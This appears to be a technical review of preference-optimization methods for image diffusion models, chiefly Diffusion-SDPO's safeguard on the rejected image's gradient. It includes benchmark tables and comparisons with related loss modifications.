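The Diffusion-SDPO paper also offers indirect evidence that curvature matters little in practice. Its learning rates were mostly small, the winner loss fell almost steadily, and the quality scores changed little over a wide range of mu. The learning rates were 10^−8 for SD 1.5 and 10^−9 for SDXL, but 10^−5 for FLUX, a thousand times the SD 1.5 rate. The paper acknowledges that the safeguard becomes less reliable where the loss curves strongly, and that ignoring rho can make the scaling noisy or biased. For future work, it suggests second-order rules, or trust regions that restrict each step to a range where the approximation is accurate.

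### Batches and optimizers

The derivation covers one pair, but each update on SD 1.5 combined 2,048 pairs. Call the example pair A, with lambda = 0.4, and suppose its winner is the loser in another pair, B, which can happen in Pick-a-Pic. Let B's winner gradient be (0, 1) and its loser gradient (1, 0). They are perpendicular, so B's safeguard coefficient is 1. Each pair's own step lowers its winner loss. But if training averages the two steps, A's winner loss rises by 0.04 and B's falls by 0.03, so the average winner loss rises.

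A limit based on the average winner gradient and the average loser gradient would protect the average winner loss in the batch, but not the loss on each winner. The shortcut can't provide such a limit, because errors on different images affect the weights through different Jacobians. Even for one pair, the derivation covers only the noise level and noise sample of the current step, so the update can make the model worse at denoising the same winner at another noise level.

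The algorithm's last line is a plain gradient descent step, but Diffusion-DPO normally uses optimizers that rescale the gradient. According to *Diffusion-RPO*, Wallace and colleagues trained SD 1.5 with AdamW and SDXL with Adafactor, and Fu and colleagues kept the official settings of the methods they extended. This rescaling can make the winner loss rise when a plain step would lower it. Suppose the winner's gradient is (2, 1) and the safeguarded gradient is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1, so a plain step lowers the winner loss. If the optimizer triples the step in the second weight, the direction becomes (1, −3), the dot product is −1, and the winner loss rises.

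*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) measured how often this kind of reversal happens with a different method, which prioritizes one objective and guarantees progress on a secondary one. With Adam, the actual step kept the guaranteed sign on 92.3% to 99.8% of steps. With gradient descent plus momentum, which mixes in earlier gradients, agreement was close to random. According to the paper, every method that modifies gradients and passes them to an adaptive optimizer has the same gap between the modified gradient and the actual step. The Adam figures are encouraging, but the rate could differ for a diffusion model trained on preference pairs.

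Practitioners therefore need to measure whether the winner is safe in a real run. Fu and colleagues advise using the training curves to choose mu, increasing it if the winner loss drifts upward or oscillates and decreasing it in small steps if the winner loss is stable but the margin has stopped improving.

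## What the tests of Diffusion-SDPO show

Fu and colleagues tested Diffusion-DPO, DSPO and DMPO with and without the safeguard. They fine-tuned SD 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each, or almost five passes through the dataset's 851,293 untied pairs.

The three host methods kept their official settings. The safeguarded versions had one extra constant, the slack, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Fu and colleagues chose it after looking at how it affected PickScore and HPS, two of the five measures in the final tests. This probably gave the safeguarded versions only a small advantage, because the scores changed little when the slack was near its best values.

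Diffusion-SDPO uses its own implementations of DPO-Positive, DMPO and the SD 1.5 version of MaPO. MaPO adds an extra loss on the winner with a fixed weight and uses no reference model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The table gives mean scores on the HPS v2 prompts:

| Method | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetics | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | 0.3480 | −0.05 |
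| SFT | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.3591 | 0.66 |
| MaPO | 0.2124 | 0.2760 | 5.69 | 0.3528 | 0.33 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.2144 | 0.2780 | 5.71 | 0.3563 | 0.37 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.3552 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 5.87 | 0.3600 | 0.62 |
| DSPO | 0.2168 | 0.2837 | 5.83 | 0.3598 | 0.65 |
| DSPO with safeguard | 0.2172 | 0.2847 | 5.85 | 0.3586 | 0.66 |
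| DMPO | 0.2131 | 0.2766 | 5.65 | 0.3551 | 0.32 |
| DMPO with safeguard | 0.2182 | 0.2848 | 5.86 | 0.3612 | 0.71 |

The safeguard raised every score for Diffusion-DPO and DMPO. In head-to-head comparisons averaged over the five measures, each method's safeguarded version beat its plain version 67.9% of the time for Diffusion-DPO, 68.9% for DMPO, and only 52.0% for DSPO. DSPO was the only method whose winner loss had not drifted upwards, so the safeguard had little to correct.

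DPO-Positive improved ImageReward over Diffusion-DPO by a little less than half as much as the safeguard did. This was one implementation at one penalty weight, and the method's inventors used weights that varied by a factor of 100. Four of the five published scores for Diffusion-KTO, another baseline, are the same to the last digit on the HPS v2 prompts as on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. This looks like a copying error, so its result is hard to use.

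The least favorable comparison for the safeguard is with SFT, which needs no rejected images. SFT scored higher than safeguarded Diffusion-DPO on HPS and ImageReward and lower on the other three measures. On all the other prompt sets, safeguarded Diffusion-DPO also had the higher PickScore and CLIP score, and SFT the higher ImageReward. On the HPS v2 prompts, only safeguarded DMPO beat SFT on all five measures.

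### Smaller gains on SDXL

SDXL is a harder test, because SFT on the Pick-a-Pic winners made it worse. These scores are again for the HPS v2 prompts:

| Method | PickScore | HPS | Aesthetics | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 6.13 | 0.3847 | 0.90 |
| SFT | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 5.97 | 0.3806 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 6.14 | 0.3840 | 1.02 |
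| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 6.13 | 0.3879 | 1.03 |

SFT lowered all five scores on all three prompt sets. Safeguarded Diffusion-DPO improved on the original SDXL in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the two exceptions were tiny drops in aesthetics.

The gain over plain Diffusion-DPO was modest. The safeguarded model won 64.6% of comparisons on PickScore and 57.8% on CLIP score, but only 53.4% on HPS, 51.9% on ImageReward and 47.8% on aesthetics. If Fu and colleagues used the 400 HPS v2 test prompts that Li and colleagues report, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. In that case, only the PickScore and CLIP score results are clearly better than chance. But PickScore is the measure most likely to favour models trained on Pick-a-Pic.

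### How much of the gain comes from moving towards SFT

Scaling down the loser's gradient makes the update mostly training on the winner. At a slack of 0.9, if the errors on the two images are equally long and the cosine between them is 0.5, the safeguard coefficient is 0.2, so the model trains on the winner at full strength and against the loser at one-fifth strength. Much of the safeguard's success could therefore come from its similarity to SFT.

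Several results on SD 1.5 fit this explanation. The safeguard moved Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward 92% of the way to the SFT score, and its HPS 88%. DSPO, which gained the least, already had almost the same scores as SFT. With the safeguard, all three methods had similar win rates against the original SD 1.5, between 77.3% and 78.0%.

The loss curves with the safeguard are also consistent with this. The loser loss fell along with the winner loss, so the model got better at denoising the rejected images, as it would from training only on similar preferred images. Fu and colleagues also found that the curves for the three objectives largely overlapped after rescaling. They take this as a sign that the safeguard corrects harmful updates whatever the objective. But removing most of the loser's effect on the update would also make the objectives more alike, since they all still train on the same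 winners.

An ablation on SD 1.5 replaced the adaptive coefficient with a fixed one:

| Method | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 |
| With fixed coefficient | 0.2158 | 0.2803 |
| With adaptive coefficient | 0.2174 | 0.2827 |

The fixed coefficient gave 63% of the improvement in PickScore and 71% of the improvement in HPS. About two-thirds of the benefit therefore came from pushing less hard against every loser, which requires no calculation of how the errors overlap. Adapting the coefficient to each pair accounts for at most the remaining third, since a better-chosen constant might have produced some of that improvement too.

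The SDXL results are the main evidence against the SFT explanation. SFT made SDXL worse, so the safeguard should have done the same if it only turned DPO into SFT, but it didn't. The best slack values are also consistent with the losers being useful on SDXL. Diffusion-DPO did best at a slack of about 0.9 on SD 1.5, where SFT works well, and about 0.6 on SDXL. For the same pair of errors, the lower value keeps four times as much of the push against the loser.

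A safeguarded update with no loser term still differs from ordinary SFT because it keeps DPO's shrinking weight. That alone could stop SDXL from imitating mediocre winners too closely. The SFT baseline may also have been trained with different settings, because Fu and colleagues used published models where they could. A matched run at a slack of 1 would help separate these effects.

### Collapse and recovery on FLUX.1-dev

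The largest effect appeared on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues trained it on 186,000 in-house preference pairs, after a vision-language model had rewritten short or vague prompts. They used a batch size of 512 and a beta of 1,000. Training took about three days on 16 A100 GPUs. The preference scores below are for Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts:

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev | DPO, rate 10^−5 | DPO, rate 10^−7 | DPO with safeguard, rate 10^−5 |
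|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.2252 | 0.1998 | 0.2253 | 0.2314 |
| HPS | 0.2889 | 0.2467 | 0.2881 | 0.2991 |
| Aesthetics | 6.07 | 5.29 | 6.07 | 6.19 |
| CLIP score | 0.3498 | 0.2573 | 0.3501 | 0.3566 |
| ImageReward | 0.99 | −0.78 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| GenEval | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DPG-Bench | 85.75 | 58.97 | 85.78 | 86.36 |

At the higher learning rate, plain DPO severely damaged the model. Its GenEval score fell by almost two-thirds, so the images often had the wrong objects, numbers, colours or positions. Every other score dropped too, so the damage went beyond layout. At a rate 100 times lower, plain DPO barely changed the model. The safeguard made the higher rate usable and improved all seven scores.

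Fu and colleagues conclude that plain DPO tends either to destabilise large flow-matching models or to leave them almost unchanged. Two learning rates are too few to establish this, and they report no result between 10^−5 and 10^−7, where plain DPO might have improved the model without destabilising it. A fair comparison would run each method at its own best learning rate, but the tests did not establish that rate for plain DPO.

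In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with plain DPO at a learning rate of 10^−6, as a baseline for their own method. GenEval rose from 0.65 to 0.66, median HPS v2.1 from 30.50 to 30.84 and median ImageReward from 1.175 to 1.185. In at least one setting, then, plain DPO improved a model without causing collapse, though the gains were small.

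Their setup differed in ways that could matter. They trained LoRA matrices, which restrict how the weights can change, and set beta to 2,000. They generated two images with FLUX itself for each of 20,000 prompts and used HPS v2.1 to pick the winner. We can't tell from their results whether plain DPO would have been stable at 10^−6 on Fu and colleagues' data, or how close it would have come to the safeguard's GenEval score of 0.71.

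The FLUX test also has no SFT baseline. This matters more here than on the older models because the safeguard coefficient was only about 0.1, so the model learned mostly from the winners. If the in-house winners were better than FLUX's own images, SFT on them might have produced much of the improvement. Lu and colleagues did test SFT on FLUX, and it raised PickScore but lowered HPS and ImageReward. But their winners were only the better of two FLUX images, so the model had less to learn from imitating them.

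### Editing with Ovis-U1

Fu and colleagues trained Ovis-U1, which has 3.6 billion parameters, on about 33,000 pairs, a mixture of generated images and edits:

| Measure | Ovis-U1 | With DPO | With DPO and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.3188 | 0.3192 | 0.3201 |
| HPS | 0.2986 | 0.2997 | 0.3082 |
| GenEval | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DPG-Bench | 83.72 | 83.78 | 84.84 |
| ImgEdit | 4.00 | 4.01 | 4.11 |
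| GEdit-Bench, English | 6.42 | 6.43 | 6.60 |

The safeguard raised both editing scores by just under 3%. Plain DPO did not change them, so there was no measured editing damage for the safeguard to undo. The model learned more from the same pairs, but this does not show that the safeguard protected structure.

The editing scores also don't show whether the model got better at following instructions or at preserving the rest of the picture. Fu and colleagues don't report measuring the unedited regions directly. Ovis-U1, like FLUX, has no SFT baseline, so the editing gain might also have come from better imitation of the winners.

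### Low cost, thin measurement

The safeguard barely slows training. Fu and colleagues measured 183 seconds per training step for Diffusion-DPO, 184 with the safeguard, and 314 for the version that computes the gradients with respect to the weights. Over 2,000 steps, the safeguard adds about half an hour to a run of a little over four days. Trying it therefore makes sense even for a developer who doubts the theory, as long as tuning the slack doesn't require many extra runs.

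All the evidence that the method improves images comes from automatic scorers. Diffusion-SDPO states that the work included no studies with human subjects, so the tests don't show whether people can see the improvement. The tests also don't measure variety, and the move towards SFT gives no particular reason to expect more or less of it.

The results also lack repeated training runs. The differences on FLUX are large enough not to need them, but many of the differences on SDXL do. *ToPO* (2026), which proposes another preference method for SD 1.5 and SDXL, uses a stronger design. It compares its method with Diffusion-DPO over three random seeds, with the same starting model, data order, optimizer and number of updates. People then judged images from 300 prompts and could declare a tie. The comparison did not include Diffusion-SDPO.

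### Two methods called SDPO

Independent tests of Diffusion-SDPO are harder to search for because an earlier method is also called SDPO. Yang and colleagues used the name in May 2025 for their importance-sampling method, which they tested on the video models CogVideoX and Wan2.1. They withdrew the paper that September because of a critical error in the main theorem and its proof. Fu and colleagues posted the first version of Diffusion-SDPO on 5 November 2025 and a second on 2 December.

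Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) renamed the earlier method *SIPO* in a version dated May 2026. *SIPO* reweights training by noise level instead of scaling down the loser. Its weight compares the model's denoising step with the step implied by the forward process. The weights dropped below 0.9 only in the first 63 of 1,000 steps, where the images are almost clean, and the method masks or reduces the updates there.

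Yang and colleagues also saw the rewards of both images fall when they trained SD 1.5 with plain Diffusion-DPO, which matches the double degradation in Fu and colleagues' curves. With importance weighting, the winner's reward rose and the loser's fell, which is the behaviour DPO is meant to produce. Diffusion-SDPO instead made the model better at denoising both images. Results for one method are therefore weak evidence about the other, and a reader who finds "SDPO" in a table of baselines has to check which method the table cites.

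### An independent comparison

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues included "SDPO" among the baselines for APO, their method for weighting errors by direction. Their reference is to Diffusion-SDPO, and they say that they loaded the official weights of methods that had released them. Fu and colleagues have released six models, one for each host method on SD 1.5 and SDXL. The table compares the ImageReward scores on SD 1.5 from Fu and colleagues' test, using safeguarded Diffusion-DPO, with those from the later re-test:

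| Prompts and test | SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-SDPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2, first test | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| HPS v2, re-test | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| PartiPrompts, first test | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| PartiPrompts, re-test | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Pick-a-Pic, first test | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Pick-a-Pic, re-test | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

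Diffusion-SDPO beat Diffusion-DPO on all three prompt sets in both tests, but in the re-test its lead shrank from 0.45 to 0.05 on the HPS v2 prompts and to a little under half its original size on the other two sets. Diffusion-SDPO scored higher than SFT on some prompt sets and lower on others, so neither test gives a firm ranking of the two.

Even the original SD 1.5, which needs no training, scored up to 0.39 higher in the re-test. Differences in evaluation can therefore shift scores by as much as many of the reported gains, so only scores within a single test are safe to compare. If Wang and colleagues used the released weights, they re-evaluated Fu and colleagues' models without repeating the training.

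On SDXL, they report how often APO beat each baseline, averaged over four measures. A lower figure is better for the baseline:

| Prompts | SDXL | SFT | Diffusion-DPO | Diffusion-SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 81.2% | 58.2% | 60.3% | 58.3% |
| PartiPrompts | 81.3% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 79.7% | 62.0% | 58.6% | 56.5% |

Diffusion-SDPO did about two points better than Diffusion-DPO against this common opponent, which is consistent with the modest gain in the first test. More surprisingly, APO beat the original SDXL about 80% of the time but beat SFT only about 60% of the time, which suggests that SFT had improved SDXL considerably. Fu and colleagues found the opposite, which is the best evidence that the safeguard does more than reproduce the effect of SFT.

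*ToPO* partly supports Fu and colleagues. On 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, SDXL with SFT scored lower than SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on all five measures, with 0.647 against 0.934 on ImageReward. But those scores come from released models, so the SFT model may be the one Fu and colleagues tested. Whether SFT on Pick-a-Pic harms SDXL seems to depend on how the SFT is done, so a matched SFT run would be more informative than another published checkpoint.

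The re-test provides some of the missing measurements, and they are unfavourable to Diffusion-SDPO. FID generally rose during training on SDXL, as it had on SD 1.5, so the safeguard did not keep the outputs close to real images. Wang and colleagues also ran a human study in which 40 professional participants each rated 50 sets of images, but it compared SDXL, Diffusion-DPO and APO and did not include Diffusion-SDPO.

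## Limiting how far the rejected image can drive training

Diffusion-SDPO rescales the rejected image's gradient without changing the loss value, and an anchor adds a term for the preferred image. Other methods change the preference loss itself. Some limit how much the loss can fall as the model's fit to the rejected image gets worse, and others change how strongly each pair, or each image in a pair, affects the model.

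### A cap on the loser's error

The most direct limit comes from robotics. *PrefPI* uses Diffusion-DPO as a baseline for steering robot policies, and the experimenters found the plain version unstable. They capped the loser's contribution:

loss = −log sigmoid( beta · [ min(L_l, kappa) − L_w ] ) + lambda · SmoothL1( max(0, L_l − kappa) )

SmoothL1 is a penalty that grows with the square of small values and linearly with large ones. The settings were kappa = 0.02, lambda = 1 and beta = 1. Until the loser's loss reaches the cap of 0.02, the objective is ordinary DPO. Above the cap, the first term no longer depends on the loser, and the second term pulls the loser's loss back towards the cap.

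With these settings, getting worse on the loser can lower the first term only from 0.693 to 0.683. Any further reduction requires the model to improve on the winner. The model can still get slightly worse on both images, but the loss on that pair rises above its starting value once L_w passes 0.02.

The right cap depends on beta. At beta = 2,500, a margin of −0.0008 already brings the DPO loss down to 0.127, so a cap of 0.02 would have no effect until long after the gradient had faded. The cap also leaves the first training steps unchanged. The winner and loser gradients have equal weight until L_l reaches kappa, so training on a pair of similar images can still raise the winner loss.

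The experiments combined the cap with gradient clipping, averaged weights, sample buffers and regular resets of the reference model. Together these changes made training much more stable, but the experiments did not measure the cap's effect separately and tested only robot policies.

### A smooth bound, and a second use for the loser

Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, needed a bound because they gave the loser an extra role. Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, which predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

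guided prediction = unprompted prediction + w · (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

An earlier method, Diff-NPO, trains a second model on the same pairs with the labels swapped and uses it for the unprompted prediction, so guidance steers away from what people dislike. Tee and colleagues' method, Diff-SNPO, trains one network for both roles, to favor the preferred image when it has a prompt and the rejected image when it doesn't.

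When they trained it with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss, the images grew steadily blurrier and the estimated likelihood of the winners fell. Tee and colleagues blame DPO's tendency to lower both likelihoods, made worse by opposite updates to shared weights. Their remedy adapts bounded DPO, which *Rethinking DPO* proposed for language models. It replaces the loser's probability with a mixture:

p_mix = lambda · p + (1 − lambda) · p_ref

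However unlikely the loser becomes under the new model, the mixture keeps a share of the reference model's probability. The loser's log-ratio can't fall below log(1 − lambda), which is −2.30 at lambda = 0.9, the value in the main tests:

| Loser's probability relative to the reference | Log-ratio in DPO | Bounded log-ratio | Loser's gradient relative to DPO, for the same pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|
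| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.66 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.22 | 0.08 |
| close to 0 | no lower limit | −2.30 | close to 0 |

For a diffusion model, the method replaces L_l in the loss with

−log( lambda · exp(−L_l) + 1 − lambda )

where both L_w and L_l now include the factor T, the number of denoising steps. (The final objective as printed lacks a minus sign before beta that the derivation includes.)

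It is unclear whether training ever reaches this bound. The experiments on SD 1.5 used beta = 2,000, a typical value when beta already includes T. If the code follows that convention, L_l stays far below 1 and the formula roughly multiplies it by 0.9, so that 0.01, for example, becomes 0.0090. The method would then amount to a fixed 10% cut in the push against the rejected image.

The next table separates the bound from the new guidance. It gives scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with 95% confidence intervals over four random seeds for image generation:

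| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.64 ± 0.09 | 0.12 ± 0.08 | 22.13 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.01 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 22.59 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the bound | 21.15 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 22.36 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.05 |
| Diff-SNPO | 22.24 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 22.69 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.06 |

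The bound alone made little difference on SD 1.5 and lowered PickScore on SDXL. It did better on the HPS v2 prompts, raising SD 1.5's ImageReward from 0.16 to 0.36. It mainly helped by making the single-network method workable. Without the bound (lambda = 1), HPS and aesthetic scores dropped sharply, while the other values of lambda scored similarly to one another.

### A penalty for the opposite drift

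A loser can also become too likely. Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, tracked this in D3PO, the online method that trains on newly generated pairs. With three different scorers supplying the preferences, the loser's log-ratio to the reference model kept rising. Their method, Revised Direct Preference Optimization (RDPO), adds a penalty for this. With R_w and R_l as the two log-ratios, now for a single denoising step, the loss is

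loss = −log sigmoid( beta · (R_w − R_l) − lambda · max(0, R_l) )

This follows the method's stated aim, but the printed formula has the opposite sign before the penalty, which would reward the model for making the rejected image more likely.

RDPO penalises a rise in the loser's likelihood, whereas DPO-Positive penalises a fall in the winner's. RDPO does not protect against double degradation, because R_l is then negative and the penalty is zero.

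The rise in R_l may not be a fault either. When the pairs are sampled from the model being trained, the average log-ratio over its outputs is KL(p ‖ p_ref), which can't be negative and grows as the model moves away from the reference. Winners and losers together must therefore become more likely on average, relative to the reference model. Penalising the rise among losers partly works by keeping the model closer to the reference.

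That tie seems useful in online training. On prompts about animals, the penalty raised D3PO's aesthetics score from 6.46 to 7.33 and its ImageReward from 0.95 to 1.14, averaged over three runs. It gave similar gains with two other online methods. The same scorers also supplied the training preferences, so the higher scores could reflect reward hacking.

Testing on unfamiliar prompts is more informative. After training on the animal prompts, D3PO scored 5.20 for aesthetics on Pick-a-Pic prompts, slightly below the original SD 1.5's 5.28, while RDPO scored 5.77. In runs three times as long, D3PO and SPO collapsed and RDPO kept improving. Too large a penalty (lambda = 10,000) also caused collapse.

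RDPO also chooses the winner at each step differently. Earlier online methods estimate the finished picture from a noisy one and score the estimate. Wu and colleagues argue that this score reflects all the denoising so far, so they use the change in score across one step instead.

In their algorithm, though, both candidates start from the same noisy image, so subtracting that image's score from both can't change which one ranks higher. Their stated reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement they report. When a sampler picked the best of eight candidates at every step, the final aesthetics score was 6.24 with their measure and 6.02 with the older one.

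### A straight line in place of the sigmoid

Li and colleagues argue that the sigmoid in the DPO loss cuts off training too early for image models, which improve through many small corrections. They think it suits language models because training can stop once the preferred answer is clearly ahead. They also say beta is hard to tune because it controls both the size of the gradient and how fast it fades.

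Linear-DPO replaces the pair's weight, beta · sigmoid(beta · margin), with

weight = 0.2 · beta · margin + 0.5, clipped to between 0.01 and 1

and multiplies the winner's error minus the loser's error by this weight. Training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The table compares it with the sigmoid, leaving out the factor of beta in front:

| beta · margin | Sigmoid | Linear-DPO |
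|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.300 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.100 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.010 |

The straight line fades sooner than the sigmoid over part of the range, but its floor of 0.01 keeps the model training on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

This is the wrong change for double degradation because the winner and loser still have equal weights and the push against the loser now never stops. Li and colleagues found that a floor above 0.01 led to over-optimisation and lower scores.

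Their second change is to the reference model. After every step, the method moves the reference slightly towards the model in training:

new reference = 0.995 · old reference + 0.005 · current model

The reference becomes an average over roughly the last 200 steps. Keeping the reference fixed did worse than updating it at 0.995, but better than updating it faster, at 0.9 or 0.99.

A moving reference makes a rise in L_w a less reliable warning sign. Suppose the model's error on the winner rises by 0.001 every 200 steps. Measured against the moving reference, L_w would stay near 0.001 even after the error had risen by 0.01 in total. Detecting the full rise requires keeping the original model and measuring L_w against it.

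These are the scores on the HPS v2 prompts:

| Method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, HPS | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.2103 | 0.2716 | 0.2288 | 0.2849 |
| SFT | 0.2176 | 0.2838 | 0.2219 | 0.2824 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2144 | 0.2754 | 0.2325 | 0.2907 |
| Linear-DPO | 0.2213 | 0.2866 | 0.2332 | 0.2924 |

Linear-DPO outperformed SFT on both SD 1.5 and SDXL, which few methods do on SD 1.5. Its PickScore lead over Diffusion-DPO was a tenth as large on SDXL as on SD 1.5. On PartiPrompts, the two methods tied on HPS v3 when applied to SDXL.

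The comparison doesn't show how much the straight line contributed, because Linear-DPO trained at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−6, far above the 10^−8 typical of Diffusion-DPO. Li and colleagues say that removing beta from the front of the weight made the higher rate possible. But they used AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor such as beta mostly cancels out. The ablations support the straight line over three other curves, although they rely on PickScore, which doesn't measure whether the winner loss rose.

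### A different penalty for leaving the reference model

The remaining changes to the loss have been tried only on language models. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL penalty from which DPO derives. They consider penalties of the form

sum over outputs of p_ref · f(u), where u = p / p_ref

The KL divergence is the case f(u) = u · log u. The DPO loss would provably be the same if the penalty covered only the responses in the dataset. Let c be the value of u at which f is lowest. If c is at most 1 and some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as a training response, then under this weaker penalty the training response can end up with at most c times its reference probability. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, so even the preferred response would lose at least 63% of its reference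 probability.

To avoid this, f should have its minimum at 1 or above. SquaredPO uses f(u) = (log u)² / 2, which has its minimum at exactly 1, and the loss becomes

loss = −log sigmoid( beta · [ log(u_w) / u_w − log(u_l) / u_l ] )

The modified loss divides each log-ratio by the ratio itself. If the winner's probability halves, its term is −1.39 instead of −0.69, so the fall raises the loss more. Pipano and colleagues describe this as a beta that adapts to each response.

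SquaredPO's formula doesn't bound the loser's term, which grows even faster than in DPO. This faster growth may protect the winner, because the gradient fades before the probabilities have moved very far. At beta = 0.01, the value in the experiments, DPO lowers the loss on a pair to 0.127 only when the two log-ratios differ by 200. SquaredPO reaches the same loss when the loser falls to about 2% of its reference probability and the winner's probability doesn't change.

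To test this, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs (passes through the data). Under DPO, 99.63% of the winners that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The gap was smaller with Qwen2-0.5B on the UltraFeedback data, at 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO reduced displacement without eliminating it, and the condition on f is necessary but not proved sufficient. The table gives the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those of the original Llama model:

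| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO made the summaries much worse after the first epoch. SquaredPO prevented the damage, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. Part of its stability could come from learning less, though Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

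An image version would need to estimate u by taking the exponential of a noisy difference in denoising errors. Small errors in that difference could become large errors in the weights.

### Keeping the two pushes in balance

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, look for a correction that works with many losses. Whatever the loss, a training step pushes towards the winner with some weight d_w and away from the loser with some weight d_l. In the notation used for Diffusion-SDPO, the winner doesn't get worse and the loser doesn't get better as long as

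(g_w·g_l) / |g_w|² ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ |g_l|² / (g_w·g_l)

They call this range the disentanglement band, and it applies when g_w·g_l is positive. Its lower limit is the condition used to derive lambda_safe. Diffusion-SDPO has no upper limit, so a large slack can also improve the model on the rejected image.

For the earlier gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the band runs from 2 to 2.5. Plain DPO's ratio of 1 falls below the band, so the winner gets worse. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. When their cosine is 0.99, the upper limit is only 2% above the lower one, which leaves almost no room for error on near-identical pairs.

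Reward calibration is designed to correct d_w / d_l to the middle of the band, where it equals |g_l| / |g_w|. This balances the two gradients in the same way as dividing each by its own length, which Yuan and colleagues suggested. If the loser's gradient is five times as long as the winner's, calibration multiplies the winner's DPO weight by 2.24 and the loser's by 0.45.

To save time, the method measures gradient lengths only in the output layer or the last adapter layers. It also averages the ratios over recent steps because single pairs give noisy values, so any one pair can still fall outside the band. Diffusion-SDPO instead computes a coefficient for each pair, but from a cruder approximation.

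On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, and raised the score of a method called DDRO from 16.53 to 36.34. The other five objectives already scored about 36 without calibration, and their scores changed by −0.05 to +0.39. On Qwen2.5-7B, where no run had failed so badly, the changes ranged from −0.05 to +1.33.

Calibration therefore rescued failing runs but did little for runs that were already working. All the objectives shared one learning rate for each model, so a lower rate might have rescued DPO as well. Calibration added little time, with Mistral-7B taking about 11.4 hours instead of 11. Chen and colleagues did not test image models, although the band's derivation does not depend on text.

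### What the loser is worth

Every safeguard that reduces the rejected image's influence on training also discards some of what the model could learn from it. This loss matters less when the preferred images already show what the model should learn.

*PrefPI* compares the two situations in simulated robot tasks, giving each method the same number of preference labels. In the first, the starting policy succeeded about half the time and people wanted it to succeed more often. Training on the preferred attempts alone worked about as well as any method, and slightly better than *PrefPI*'s own method on two of the three tasks. This was enough because the policy could already do the task.

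In the second situation, the goal was behaviour that the starting policy almost never produced, such as moving an object much further. Training on the preferred attempts alone barely changed the policy, while DPO, which also used the rejected attempts, changed it measurably. This version of DPO capped how much the rejected attempts could contribute. A looser cap might have moved the policy further or made training unstable again.

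Contrasting preferred attempts with the average helps here because it shows which direction to improve in. Suppose a robot lifts an object 10 cm on average, and the preferred attempts average 12 cm. Training the robot to copy those attempts leads to 12 cm. The difference between the two averages shows that higher is better, and a method that uses this difference can train the robot to lift higher than in any attempt in the data.

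The image results fit this pattern. SFT on Pick-a-Pic's preferred images improves SD 1.5. In Li and colleagues' test, however, it lowered SDXL's scores, while both preference methods raised them. Reducing the rejected image's influence on training should therefore do little harm to SD 1.5 and more to SDXL.

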